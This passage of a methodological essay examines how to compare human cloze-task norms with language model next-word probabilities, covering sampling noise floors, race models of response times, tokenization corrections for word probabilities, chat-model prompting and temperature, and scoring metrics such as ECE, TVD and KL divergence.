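The shuffling could not have revealed this error. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues call their method a bootstrap, but a standard bootstrap draws answers with replacement, so each resample differs. Each of their shuffles contains every answer exactly once, so all 1,000 curves end at the raw entropy of the full sample, even if that value is too low.

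Averaging the curves also hides random error. A researcher who collects 100 answers has only one sample, and for the illustrative sentence with twelve one-off words, the standard error of its raw entropy is about 0.18 bits. In the paper's own example, 100 people complete a sentence about tea with *sugar* (82), *honey* (12) and *stevia* (6), and one further person who writes *lemon* raises the entropy by 0.07 bits, fourteen times the threshold.

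The researchers attribute the gap between 81 and 111 answers to language. But the two databases also differ in their sentences, participants and cleaning, so this comparison can't show that German needs more answers than English. The researchers also suggest that Ren and colleagues needed about 1,000 guesses per context to estimate the entropy of the next character because sentence context restricts words more sharply than characters. But there are far fewer characters than words, which should make the bias smaller for characters. A stricter standard of convergence in Ren and colleagues' study might explain the difference.

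### The noise floor

Two groups of people with identical expectations will still produce different norms. Total variation distance (TVD) measures this difference as half the sum of the absolute differences between each word's shares in the two groups. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no word in common. The noise floor is the TVD that sampling alone would produce between two groups.

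Suppose again that two words are equally likely, and that each group has two people. If a people in one group and b in the other give the first word, the TVD is |a − b|/2. The groups match exactly with probability 6/16, differ by one answer with probability 8/16, and differ by two with probability 2/16. The average TVD is 0.5 × 8/16 + 1 × 2/16, or 0.375, even though both groups' answers come from the same distribution.

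For larger groups there is a convenient approximation. With n answers per group, the difference between a word's two shares has a variance of 2p(1 − p)/n. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding up the words and halving gives

noise floor ≈ Σ √(p(1 − p)) / √(πn)

In the two-person case, this approximation gives 0.40, close to the true 0.375. The sum in the numerator is 1.2 for the toast sentence, 3 for ten equally likely words and almost 10 for a hundred. A less constrained context therefore raises the noise floor even when the number of answers stays the same. The approximation is inaccurate when most words are expected to appear less than once among the answers, so the values below are calculated from exact probabilities.

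| Average TVD between two groups | 20 answers each | 50 answers each | 100 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast sentence (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 equally likely words | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 100 equally likely words | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

If a hundred words were equally likely, even two groups of 100 people would appear to disagree about half the time. Ilia and Aziz split the Provo answers into halves of about 20 people each and measured an average disagreement of 0.42 between them, slightly more than would be expected if ten words were equally likely.

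Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020), in *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, prove a related result without assuming any limit on the number of possible words. The expected TVD between a sample of m answers and the true distribution is at most the average of Σ√p̂ / √m, which researchers can estimate from the sample alone. They also show that no other method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The bound is too loose to serve as a noise floor, since for the toast sentence with 40 answers it is about 0.26, while the actual expected distance is about 0.08. But the result confirms that the error depends on how widely the probability is spread, and that a better estimation method won't eliminate it.

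By the same approximation, the number of answers needed to estimate a whole distribution depends on the context. For the average distance between the norms and the true distribution to fall to 0.1, the toast sentence needs about 25 answers, a context with ten equally likely words needs about 140, and one with a hundred needs about 1,600.

Researchers often estimate a noise floor by splitting the human answers in half and measuring the distance between the halves. Ilia and Aziz did this, repeating the split 20 times. The result shows fairly well how closely one small group of people predicts another, but it is too lenient a target for a model, because a model's probabilities can be known exactly and then contain no sampling error. A perfect model of the toast sentence would have an average distance of about 0.08 from all 40 human answers, half the 0.16 expected between two groups of 20. With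 a hundred equally likely words, the distances would be 0.67 and 0.83, respectively. A model that only matches the distance between the halves may therefore still have considerable room for improvement.

Sampling from the model adds noise. Ilia and Aziz drew 1,000 words per context from GPT-2, but only 40 from BLOOM, a much larger open model, to save computing time. They chose 40 after testing how much using smaller samples changed the distances measured for GPT-2. Even so, BLOOM's distances include more sampling error than GPT-2's, which makes BLOOM look slightly worse.

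The noise floor also affects how to interpret one of Ilia and Aziz's main findings. Of the features they tested, the distance between two groups of human answers best predicted GPT-2's distance from people. They conclude that GPT-2 performs poorly where many continuations are plausible, but even a perfect model would show some of this pattern, because sampling error is largest in those contexts. To isolate GPT-2's own error, researchers would need to subtract, for each context, the distance expected of a perfect model.

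### Heard and read sentences

Splitting one group's answers measures only sampling error. It can't show whether a different group, or a different way of presenting the sentences, would give other norms. The Munich data allow a limited test of this, because one group heard and another read the same 246 sentences. The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* reports that the two groups' norms correlated at 0.96 for entropy and 0.95 for the share of the most common word.

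Such correlations are easier to reach when sentences range from very constrained to very open, as these did. They are also unaffected by a constant difference like the one found here. When people heard the sentences, entropy was 0.31 bits higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47 across sentences, while the share of the most common word was only 0.02 lower.

Part of this gap probably arises because the readers gave fewer answers per sentence. Dividing each group's total answers by its number of sentences gives about 69 for the readers and 122 for the listeners. The raw entropy of the smaller sample should be lower even if both groups had the same expectations. Under the Miller–Madow formula, this difference in sample size would produce a gap of 0.13 bits if each sentence had 30 possible words, and the full 0.31 bits if each had about 70. Recalculating both sets from equal numbers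 of answers would show how much of the gap is real.

Some differences between the groups seem to be real. If the two groups had identical distributions, sampling error would give the difference in the most common word's share a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 across sentences. The observed standard deviation was 0.10. Listening is one possible cause, but the listeners were also younger (22 on average, against 30 for the readers) and had only 3.5 seconds to speak.

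## What a single typed answer reveals about a person's expectations

Even with unlimited answers, norms would show only how often people write each word. When people have several words in mind, the way they choose one affects how well those proportions reflect their expectations.

### From an expectation to a word

According to the sampling account, also called probability matching, a person who expects *butter* with probability 0.6, *jam* with 0.3 and *honey* with 0.1 draws an answer at random with those probabilities. Smith and Levy (2011) note in *Cloze but no cigar* that cloze probabilities would then equal people's own probabilities, at least if we ignore differences between people. *Clozing the Gap* used the same idea when it sampled words from GPT-2 to imitate a group of participants.

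On the best-guess account, this person writes *butter* every time, and *jam* appears in the norms only because other people prefer it. *Generating and Measuring Predictions in Language Processing* (Nakamura, 2023) describes a stronger version, in which people have only one word in mind at any moment and so have no spread of expectations to report.

Staub, Grant and colleagues (2015) proposed a race model in *The influence of cloze probability and item constraint on cloze task response time*. In this model, the context activates several words at once, and the person produces whichever word first reaches a threshold. How quickly each word's activation builds up varies from one occasion to the next, so the person sometimes gives a less common answer.

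In a race, a word's share of the answers depends on the random variation in finishing times as well as on the word's strength. Say *butter* takes 800 milliseconds on average to reach the threshold and *jam* takes 900. If both times vary normally with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, *jam* wins 24% of the time. With the same averages and a standard deviation of 300, it wins 41%. The norms would still rank the two words correctly, but neither percentage need match the probability anyone assigns to *jam*.

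### Cloze answers against real text

Smith and Levy compared cloze answers with what writers actually put next. They took 300 four-word sentence openings from a trillion-word collection of web text. Each opening occurred there at least 250 times, often enough to count what followed. They asked students at UC San Diego to continue the openings and analyzed answers from 134, after excluding six who admitted to using Google. Most sentence norms require participants to end the sentence with their answer, but these participants did not have to, because they could type more than one word.

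| Opening | Next word | Share in web text | Share of cloze answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% |
| In the winter and | spring | 66% | 40% |
| | summer | 4.2% | 32% |
| | fall | 2.3% | 19% |
| After a cup of | coffee | 39.6% | 28% |
| | tea | 39.1% | 61% |
| It usually takes the | form | 34% | 1.5% |
| | cake | never observed | 8.3% |

The probabilities from participants' answers and from web text correlated at only 0.52 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was 0.59 when Smith and Levy used scanned American books instead of the web. Participants wrote *role* 42% of the time. If they had known web text accurately, they would have written it about 94% of the time when sampling, and almost always when giving their best guess.

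Smith and Levy modeled the probability of an answer as proportional to its probability in text raised to a power, with further adjustments for properties of the word. A power of 1 means that people match the text. A higher power exaggerates the lead of the most likely word, as would happen if people gave their best guess, and a power between 0 and 1 flattens the distribution. They estimated the power at 0.79 for both the web and the books. Without the adjustments for word properties, this power would change the toast probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.55, 0.32 and 0.13, and raise the entropy from 1.30 to 1.39 bits. The flattening was stronger in contexts where one word was clearly the most likely in the text.

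That counts against the idea that people all have the same accurate knowledge and each give their best guess, but it does not show that individuals sample. Pooling people with different favorites also flattens a distribution. Errors in the text probabilities would have the same effect, since students don't read a representative sample of the web and noise in a predictor usually weakens its estimated effect.

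The participants' preference for words related to the context may explain why so many wrote *fall*. English speakers usually say "fall and winter", which makes *fall* rare after "In the winter and", but *winter* brings *fall* to mind. Such a bias might affect only the answers people type, or also what they expect while reading. Smith and Levy tested this by having 38 other students read sentences that began with 179 of the openings, each continued by one of two chosen words. They measured the reading time for the chosen word and the word after it.

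Smith and Levy found that cloze probability predicted reading time even after they accounted for probability in text, while probability in text added nothing significant once they accounted for cloze. In the web analysis, the result held when they also controlled for familiarity, concreteness and the other word properties. With the smaller book dataset, the cloze effect was no longer significant after those controls. They provisionally concluded that readers share at least some of the biases in cloze answers. Because the experiment was small and they had chosen its words to separate the two measures, it doesn't show how much of the mismatch comes from the cloze task itself.

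### How long people take to answer

Response times help distinguish the accounts. Staub and colleagues showed people unfinished sentences and measured how long they took to start saying a continuation. People gave more common answers faster. In Nakamura's straight-line fit to these data, the average time fell by about 55 milliseconds for every ten-percentage-point rise in a word's share of answers.

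Simple sampling doesn't explain why people give rare answers more slowly, because drawing a rare word should take no longer than drawing a common one. The idea that each person has only one word in mind doesn't explain it either. If *honey* is the only word that occurs to a few people, they should say it as quickly as others say *butter*. A race between words explains the pattern, since a word that gains activation quickly tends to win both often and early.

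The race account also explains why, among answers with the same share, people produced those in constraining contexts faster. An uncommon answer in such a context has a strong competitor, so it wins only if it is fast. If the favorite would have taken 600 milliseconds, another word must take less than 600 to win. In a less constraining context, where the competitors need 900 milliseconds, that word could win at 850.

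A race between candidate words can produce the same distribution of answers as sampling from a person's probabilities. This happens when each word's finishing time follows an exponential distribution with a rate proportional to that word's probability. But the average winning time is then the same for every word, which contradicts the measured times. Any race that fits the data must therefore work differently, and how often each word wins need not match the person's underlying expectations.

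Staub and colleagues assumed that the words race independently. Nakamura found that this version could reproduce the direction of the effect, but came close to its size only when response times varied too much. With a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds in finishing times, simulated answers sped up by only 8 milliseconds for every ten points of share, compared with 55 in the experiment. A standard deviation of 500 gave 52, but made the times for common answers vary more than they did in the experiment. Nakamura got 47 with much less variation by letting strongly activated words slow down their competitors. If words do interfere with one another like this, a word's share depends partly on which other words the context brings to mind.

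Nakamura's simulations also suggest that high entropy doesn't show whether a sentence brings many good endings to mind or hardly any. Answers are widely spread in both cases, but the average response time differs, because people answer quickly when at least one candidate is strong. Untimed norms therefore can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

The process may also change with age. *Case Clozed* reports a study by Lee and colleagues in which adults answered faster in constraining contexts, whether their answer was common or rare. Children aged 4 to 12 were faster in these contexts only when they gave a common answer, possibly because children consider fewer candidates.

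### Certain people who disagree, and people who are undecided

Norms pool one answer from each person, so they mix disagreement between people with uncertainty within each person. Two hypothetical towns could both produce norms of 0.5 for *butter* and 0.5 for *jam* as the ending of the toast sentence, with an entropy of one bit. In the first town, half the residents are certain of *butter* and half are certain of *jam*. In the second, every resident gives each word a 50% chance and picks one at random.

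If p̄ is the average of the individual distributions pᵢ, the entropy of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average H(pᵢ) + average KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

The average entropy of the individual distributions measures how undecided people are, and the average divergence measures how much they differ from one another. The entire bit of entropy comes from differences between people in the town where each resident is certain, and from indecision in the other town. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the two towns, provided that each person's second answer is drawn independently of the first.

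| Population | Average entropy of one person (bits) | Same person repeats the answer | Two people match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half certain of *butter*, half certain of *jam* | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Half give *butter* 0.9, half give *jam* 0.9 | 0.47 | 82% | 50% |
| Everyone gives both words 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

A language model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 matches the norms of all three populations. That is the right prediction for an unknown resident of any of them, but it doesn't show how uncertain any one resident is.

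### Asking the same people again

Sterner, Greve and Knolle (2025) came close to this test in *Temporal stability of semantic predictions in subclinical autistic and schizotypal personality traits*. They played 240 German sentence beginnings to 115 people, mostly young women, who said the missing last word as quickly as they could and then typed it. A third of the sentences were highly predictable, a third moderately so and a third quite open. About two weeks later, the participants heard the sentences again over two sessions, mixed with an equal number of new ones. After each answer, they rated how sure they were that they had heard the sentence before.

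Sterner and colleagues analyzed the odds of giving an identical answer. Converting the coefficients of their model into probabilities gives these approximate repeat rates for a typical participant and sentence:

| Predictability of the sentence | Participant recognized it | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 83% |
| Medium | 64% | 38% |
| Low | 39% | 14% |

People usually gave the same answer again when a sentence had an obvious ending, and usually changed it when many endings were possible. This is hard to explain if people report a fixed best guess, because they would then give the same word each time, however many alternatives there were. A best guess could still change if several words were almost tied and a small fluctuation put a different one ahead, but this explanation is very close to a race between the candidate words.

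Some repetition probably reflects memory of the earlier answer. This would explain why people repeated themselves more often when they recognized a sentence, and why recognition made the biggest difference for less predictable sentences, where there were more words to choose from. But participants rated their recognition only after giving the new answer, so arriving at the same word may have made the sentence seem familiar. Giving a word the first time may also have made people more likely to think of it again, even when they did not recognize the sentence.

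The rates for unrecognized sentences are therefore a better guide to stable expectations than the rates for recognized ones, but they could still be too high or too low. Longer gaps between sessions would help, because memory of a particular answer should fade faster than a lasting expectation.

To find out how much of the pooled entropy comes from differences between people, we would also need to know how often two participants gave the same answer to the same sentence. If two strangers matched 14% of the time on the open sentences, and individuals also repeated their own answers 14% of the time, that would suggest that most of the spread exists within each person. If strangers matched much less often than individuals repeated themselves, that would mean that people have lasting preferences of their own. Sterner and colleagues modeled only repetition by the same person.

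Participants with more schizotypal traits (mild forms of the experiences and habits of thought associated with schizophrenia) changed their answers more often on highly predictable sentences. The effect was small. For recognized sentences, a score one standard deviation above average corresponded to a repeat rate of about 88%, compared with about 90% for an average score.

### When one expectation has several names

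Someone who is sure that a sentence will end with a seat for several people may write *sofa* one day and *couch* the next. Sterner and colleagues would count this as a changed answer. If half the participants wrote *sofa* and half wrote *couch*, the norms would show one bit of entropy even though everyone expected the same thing.

Nair, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for the contribution of semantic factors to speeded cloze production times*, looked for effects of related meanings in Staub and colleagues' response-time data. They used the language model RoBERTa to represent each answer as a list of numbers, then grouped answers with similar representations. For the prompt "The internet review trashed the ___", for example, *article* and *story* formed one group with 16.1% of the answers, and *artist*, *celebrity*, *author*, *actress* and *writer* formed another with 25.8%.

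People responded faster when their word belonged to a group with a large combined share, even after Nair and colleagues accounted for the word's own share. They were slightly slower when participants had also given other words from that group. A likely explanation is that an expected meaning activates all the words that fit it, and these words compete to be spoken. Like Nakamura's simulations, these results are evidence against a race between independent words. They also imply that a single word's share can understate how strongly people expected its meaning.

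The groups are much looser than sets of synonyms. One contained *actress* and *author*, and another contained *restaurant*, *campus* and *website*. Merging answers by group would remove real differences in what people expected. A test of next-word probabilities should keep even answers that mean nearly the same thing separate, like *street* and *streets*, but merging such answers can help show whether people were unsure what would come next or only what to call it.

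### Other ways to ask

Most norming studies let participants take as long as they like, which gives them time to reflect. *Prediction in reading* contrasts this with ordinary reading, where the eyes typically rest on a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds. A time limit might bring answers closer to what people expect as they read. According to Nakamura, timed and untimed cloze probabilities correlated at 0.91 in work by Staub and colleagues, so time pressure left the broad pattern intact. The distributions could still have become generally flatter or sharper despite that correlation.

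The time people have to answer affects which words they choose. Nakamura and Phillips (2021), in *Online cloze evidence for rapid use of lexical and grammatical cues*, gave Japanese speakers a noun with a grammatical marker showing whether it was the subject or the object, and asked for a verb. In one condition participants had to start speaking within 1.2 seconds, and in the other between 1.6 and 2.8 seconds. With more time, they chose verbs more closely related to the noun. Even the fast answers almost always fit the noun's grammatical role, and only about 6% fit the opposite role better.

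How participants see the context can also affect their answers. Hristova, Lemke and colleagues, in *The Presentation Format in Cloze Tasks Influences Syntactic Predictability*, were concerned that the standard task misses the effect of fading memory on what people can predict. They found that the format changed the predictability of grammatical structure but not of meaning.

Asking each person for several words, as in the European Portuguese norms, reveals alternatives that a single answer leaves out. This could in principle distinguish the two towns, since people who are certain of *butter* should have nothing to add. But asking for three words encourages people to search for more.

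When participants rate how predictable a given word is, even a word that nobody would type gets a score. But the ratings are not probabilities. *Generalized Measures of Anticipation and Responsivity in Online Language Processing* (2024) reports that a word's probability in a language model predicts cloze answers better than its surprisal does, while surprisal predicts ratings better. A drop in probability from 0.5 to 0.05 raises surprisal as much as a drop from 0.05 to 0.005. In cloze proportions, the second drop is only a tenth as large as the first, and with 40 answers it would often be undetectable.

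Ratings also seem to capture something different about reading than cloze probabilities do. De Varda and colleagues collected both measures for the same sentences and found that ratings best predicted brain responses and self-paced reading times, while cloze probabilities best predicted how long the eyes first rested on a word. Neither measure can simply replace the other. Because ratings are given to words one at a time, they do not have to add up to a next-word distribution.

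Bets could elicit a whole distribution from one person. Suppose a participant divides 100 points among possible next words, and the payoff is the logarithm of the share placed on the word that actually follows. If the participant believes p and bets q, the expected payoff is Σ p(w) log q(w). This falls short of its maximum by KL(p‖q), so a participant who wants the highest expected payoff should bet what they believe. One round of questions would then distinguish the two towns. But people would have to list the alternatives and put numbers on them, which is far from what they do when they read. They would also have to reserve some points for words they hadn't thought of, because a zero on the word that follows makes the loss infinite.

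## Putting model tokens and human words on one scale and scoring the match

People answer a cloze task with whole words, while a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. The toast example depended on every token being a word. Jacobs and Grobol checked whether this holds for the answers in Peelle and colleagues' norms, using the vocabulary of the Pythia models. About half of the answers were single tokens, and the average distinct answer took 1.64 tokens.

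### Why token probabilities are not word probabilities

In most models' vocabularies, the first token of a word includes the space before it, so tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends. *Clozing the Gap* gives the example of *carpet* split into *car* and *pet*. Suppose the context is "She vacuumed the ___" and the model gives *car* a probability of 0.30. After *car*, the model gives *pet* a probability of 0.80, a space or punctuation mark 0.15, and other letters 0.05. After *carpet*, the word ends with probability 0.95.

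The usual method multiplies the probabilities of a word's tokens. This gives *car* 0.30 and *carpet* 0.30 × 0.80, or 0.24, so *car* looks like the likelier thing to vacuum. *Carpet* can never score higher than *car* under this method, because its probability is *car*'s multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The two probabilities also add up to 0.54, although all the words that start with the token *car* should share only 0.30. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound for Calculating Word Probabilities*, prove that a model's word probabilities can sum to more than 1 under this method. In the extreme case, the model is certain that the next token is *car* and that *pet* follows it, so *car* and *carpet* each get a probability of 1.

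The remedy is to count the end of the word as part of the word. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently:

P(word | context) = P(the word's tokens | context) × P(a new word starts next | context and word) / P(a new word starts next | context)

The denominator is needed because a participant can see that the last word of the context is complete, while the model may assign some probability to letters that would extend it. The denominator is usually close to 1, and the example sets it to exactly 1. *Car* then gets 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.045, and *carpet* gets 0.24 × 0.95, or 0.228.

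The score for a sentence-final word depends on what counts as the end of the word. Oh and Schuler count a word as ended only when the next token begins with a space. But a period attaches directly to the word before it, and a good model should give a period high probability after "He hated bees and feared encountering a hive". Counting only spaces would therefore remove most of the probability of *hive*. Pimentel and Meister let the researcher decide whether punctuation ends a word, and they always count the end of the text. For sentence-final answers, both punctuation and the end of the text should count. When the norms show a period after the blank, as Bloom and Fischler's did, counting only continuations made of one word and then a period would match the human task more closely. It would also exclude *some* and *a* after "She spread her toast with".

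In *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics*, Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues (2024) dispute that the correction is a matter of right and wrong. They point out that eye-tracking researchers usually assign a space to the word after it. They would convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities for strings of characters, and let each experiment determine which string to measure. Their objection concerns reading times and is weaker for cloze answers. A participant who submits *car* has finished the word, so the model's probability for *car* has to include the probability that the word ends there. Pimentel and Meister note that the character method gives the same result as the correction if one adds up the probabilities of all the characters that can end a word.

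A space at the end of the context can also distort a word's probability. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the beginning of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned *one* a probability of 0.98. When they added a space at the end, the probability fell to 0.0000005, because the usual token for *one* includes the space before it. Copying a sentence from a set of norms and deleting only the blank can leave the same trailing space.

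A smaller problem is that the same word can be split into tokens in several ways, and the word's exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these splits. In another of Vieira and colleagues' examples, an unusual split of *Hello* into two tokens had a probability of about 0.00002, against 0.98 for the usual one. Leaving out such unusual splits will rarely change a comparison with 100 human answers.

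### Three procedures

The exact procedure starts from the words that people gave. The researcher removes any space at the end of the context, splits each answer into tokens, multiplies their probabilities and applies the correction for the end of the word. The result contains no sampling error, and rare words cost no more effort than common ones. There is no need to list the model's whole vocabulary of words to calculate the total variation distance (TVD) from the human shares p, because the distance equals

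Σ max(p(w) − q(w), 0)

and a word that nobody gave adds nothing to this sum. The model's entropy is harder to get, since it depends on every word the model might produce.

The second procedure is to sample whole words. Ilia and Aziz let the model continue each context long enough to pass the end of a word, joined the tokens, kept the first complete word and counted how often each word came up. They threw out continuations with no complete word, which were 0.05% of those from GPT-2. *Clozing the Gap* instead draws one token at a time until the next one begins with a space or is a punctuation mark, and cuts the word off after three tokens. Sampling handles word endings and unusual splits without a formula, but it adds noise. In 100 draws, *car* would appear four or five times on average, with a standard error of two.

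The third and cheapest procedure uses only the first token of each answer, as Jacobs and Grobol did.

| Word | Exact probability | Product of the word's tokens | First token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *car* | 0.045 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| *carpet* | 0.228 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Apart from the small effects of the denominator and unusual splits, using the probability of a word's first token can only overstate the word's probability, because other words can start with the same token. The Pythia models' top predictions for the sentence about bees included *h*, which may be the start of *hive*, and *was*, which may be the start of *wasp*. Jacobs and Grobol report that their best model gave too little probability to most human answers. The first-token shortcut cannot have caused that finding, and the true shortfall is probably larger. The shortcut's effect on rankings is less clear, because it inflates some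 words' probabilities much more than others.

Comparing first tokens is fairer if the researcher also reduces each human answer to its first token. Ilia and Aziz tried this and got results similar to those for whole words. They still preferred whole words because each model has its own vocabulary, so researchers would be comparing two models against different versions of the human data.

### What changes with a chat model

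A base model continues the sentence it receives, but a researcher has to ask a chat model for a word, and the wording of the request affects the distribution. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was simulating 100 people of different backgrounds, and they tried two prompts at the same temperature. In the first, they asked for a possible word and mentioned creative answers, mistakes and surprising choices. In the second, they demanded exactly one plausible next word. With 100 sampled answers per English sentence, the entropies were on average 1.06 bits higher than the human values for the first prompt and 0.61 bits lower for the second. A chat model's score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and a researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best one has partly fitted the model to the norms.

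Asking a model for many words at once does not show how often it would give each one. Besides prompting ChatGPT 40 separate times, Ilia and Aziz asked it once for 40 plausible words. If the words in the list are all different, each has a share of 1/40. For a sentence that everyone completes with *stamp*, the TVD would be at least 0.975, even if ChatGPT listed *stamp* first.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the program draws a token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues used 1.5 to get more varied answers. At that temperature, a model with exactly the right toast probabilities would produce *butter*, *jam* and *honey* with probabilities of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.16, and its entropy would rise from 1.30 to 1.44 bits. The effect can be much larger with a real vocabulary,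 because thousands of rare tokens gain probability together. Some flattening may be justified, since the power of 0.79 that Smith and Levy fitted to cloze answers corresponds to a temperature of about 1.27. But if the temperature is chosen to imitate how people answer, the comparison no longer tests the model's own prediction of text.

Some interfaces report probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and for GPT-4o the limit was 20. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues merged tokens that differed only in spaces, capitals or punctuation, then rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A distribution over 20 words has an entropy of at most log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, and some human distributions in the norms are well above that. With the first prompt, the top-20 method gave entropies that were 0.40 bits too low on average, while sampling gave entropies that were 1.06 bits too high. The cutoff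 probably explains part of this gap. Temperature may explain some of the rest, if the interface calculates the reported probabilities before applying it. For the open models in the same study, the team kept 70 tokens, which raises the limit to 6.13 bits, so the comparison between models is not quite even.

A stronger step is to rescale the model's probabilities so that the words people gave sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.12 to *butter*, 0.06 to *jam*, 0.02 to *honey* and 0.80 to all other words. After rescaling, the three words have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which match the human proportions exactly. This is reasonable if the 0.80 was on *some* and *a*, since participants had to finish the sentence in one word, but it hides a serious error if the 0.80 was on *gravel*. Jacobs and Grobol report results both with and without this step, which is the safer practice.

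Newer commercial models offer less access to token probabilities and sampling settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. A thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message for the GPT-5 series stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the model ignores any temperature a user sets. Where these restrictions apply, the only option is to sample repeatedly at the provider's own settings. This is also the more sensible method for a model that reasons before it answers, because its answer depends on the preceding reasoning, and repeated samples average over many lines of reasoning while a single list of token probabilities reflects only one.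 Models with published weights have none of these restrictions, and a base model needs no prompt beyond the context.

### Calibration against the majority answer

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the N cases into bins according to the model's confidence, which is the probability of its top answer. Each bin B then has an average confidence and an accuracy, the share of cases in which the top answer was right:

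ECE = Σ (|B|/N) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

Many datasets count the answer that most people gave as the correct one. Baan and colleagues show that expected calibration error (ECE) then fails as a measure of calibration when people legitimately disagree. Suppose that 60% of people complete each of 100 sentences with one word and 40% with another. A model that copies these proportions has a confidence of 0.6 every time, but its top answer is always the majority answer, so its accuracy is 1 and its ECE is 0.4. A model that gives the majority answer a probability of 1 has an ECE of 0, although it gives no probability to the answer that 40% of people gave.

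Baan and colleagues confirmed this with real data. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A program that reported the human proportions had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a RoBERTa model trained for the task. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average TVD from the human proportions fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment removed some of the worst errors but made some of the best predictions worse.

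The problem comes from counting only the majority answer as right. If a randomly chosen person's answer counts as right instead, the 60/40 copy is right 60% of the time and has an ECE of 0. The same holds for scoring against the words that actually came next in a text, provided they follow the same proportions. ECE against actual next words is therefore meaningful when the texts are a fair sample of what the model should predict, the model has not memorized them, and each bin contains enough cases. It can still miss errors that cancel out across contexts, as with the predictor of coin tosses. The Provo passages supply actual next words to score against, but the norms of Peelle and colleagues do not.

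On Provo, Ilia and Aziz measured an ECE of 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for the human answers, both scored against the words in the original texts. They take such results as evidence that ECE can't be trusted here, but this one is understandable, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict what writers put next and the participants had no such training. Small samples also inflate the human figure, because the most common answer gets some of its lead by chance. With ten equally likely words and 40 answers, the top word's share averages about 0.18, although each word's true probability is 0.10. Baan and colleagues' objection applies fully to ECE scored against the human majority. There the human answers had an ECE of 0.60 and GPT-2 had 0.20. Since the human distribution always agrees with its own majority, 0.60 means only that the top answer's share averaged about 40%.

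### Scores that compare whole distributions

TVD avoids the problem by comparing all the probabilities in each context:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

Total variation distance (TVD) is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of words, as Baan and colleagues explain. With a TVD of 0.2, the two distributions differ by at most 0.2 in the probability that the next word belongs to a given set. TVD can be computed even when some words have a probability of zero, but errors on rare words barely affect it. If a model gives 0.000001 to a word with a true probability of 0.01, the error adds at most 0.01 to the distance.

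TVD also needs many answers per context. With a single answer w, it equals 1 − q(w). A model with the right toast probabilities would then average 0.54, while one that gave *butter* a probability of 1 would get a better score of 0.40 on average. The overconfident model's advantage disappears as answers accumulate, but a researcher with only two or three answers per context should not use TVD to choose between models.

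KL divergence, Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)], is far more sensitive to rare words. If one person in 100 gives a word to which the model assigns a probability of 0.00000001, that answer adds 0.2 bits. If the model gives that word zero probability, the divergence is infinite. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but a list of 20 tokens or a sample of 40 words leaves thousands of other words with zero probability. Reversing the two distributions makes the problem worse, because the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a word that nobody wrote. Smoothing removes the infinities, but the result then depends on how much probability the researcher reserves for unseen words.

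A related score needs no smoothing of the human data. For N answers w₁ to w_N, the average log score is

(1/N) Σ log₂ q(wᵢ)

This score is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so higher is better. A model gets the best expected score by matching the human probabilities, even if there is only one answer per context. One model's score is hard to interpret on its own because the best possible average varies by sentence. It is −1.30 bits for the toast sentence and 0 for a sentence that everyone completes with *stamp*. When two models are scored on the same answers, the human entropy cancels, and the difference in their scores estimates the difference in their KL divergences. To say how far one model is from perfect, a researcher still has to estimate the human entropy. The score is also negative infinity if the model gives any answer a probability of zero, so it works best with exact probabilities.

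Some researchers compare only the order of the words. Spearman's rank correlation for n words without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A model that gives three words 0.34, 0.33 and 0.32 can have a perfect correlation with people who gave them 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. Ties are common, since many human answers occur only once. The choice of words matters as well. Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, ranked only the words that people gave and ignored any others that the model preferred, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. For the sentence about bees, the top five predictions of one small Pythia model included *new* and *pest*, neither of which was among the five most common human answers. Under this method, a word that no participant gave costs the model nothing, however high it ranks.

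Entropy error is the model's entropy minus the human entropy. Pivel-Villanueva and colleagues averaged it with its sign, to find bias, and without its sign, to find the typical size of the error. They also used Lin's concordance coefficient,

2rσₕσₘ / [σₕ² + σₘ² + (μₕ − μₘ)²]

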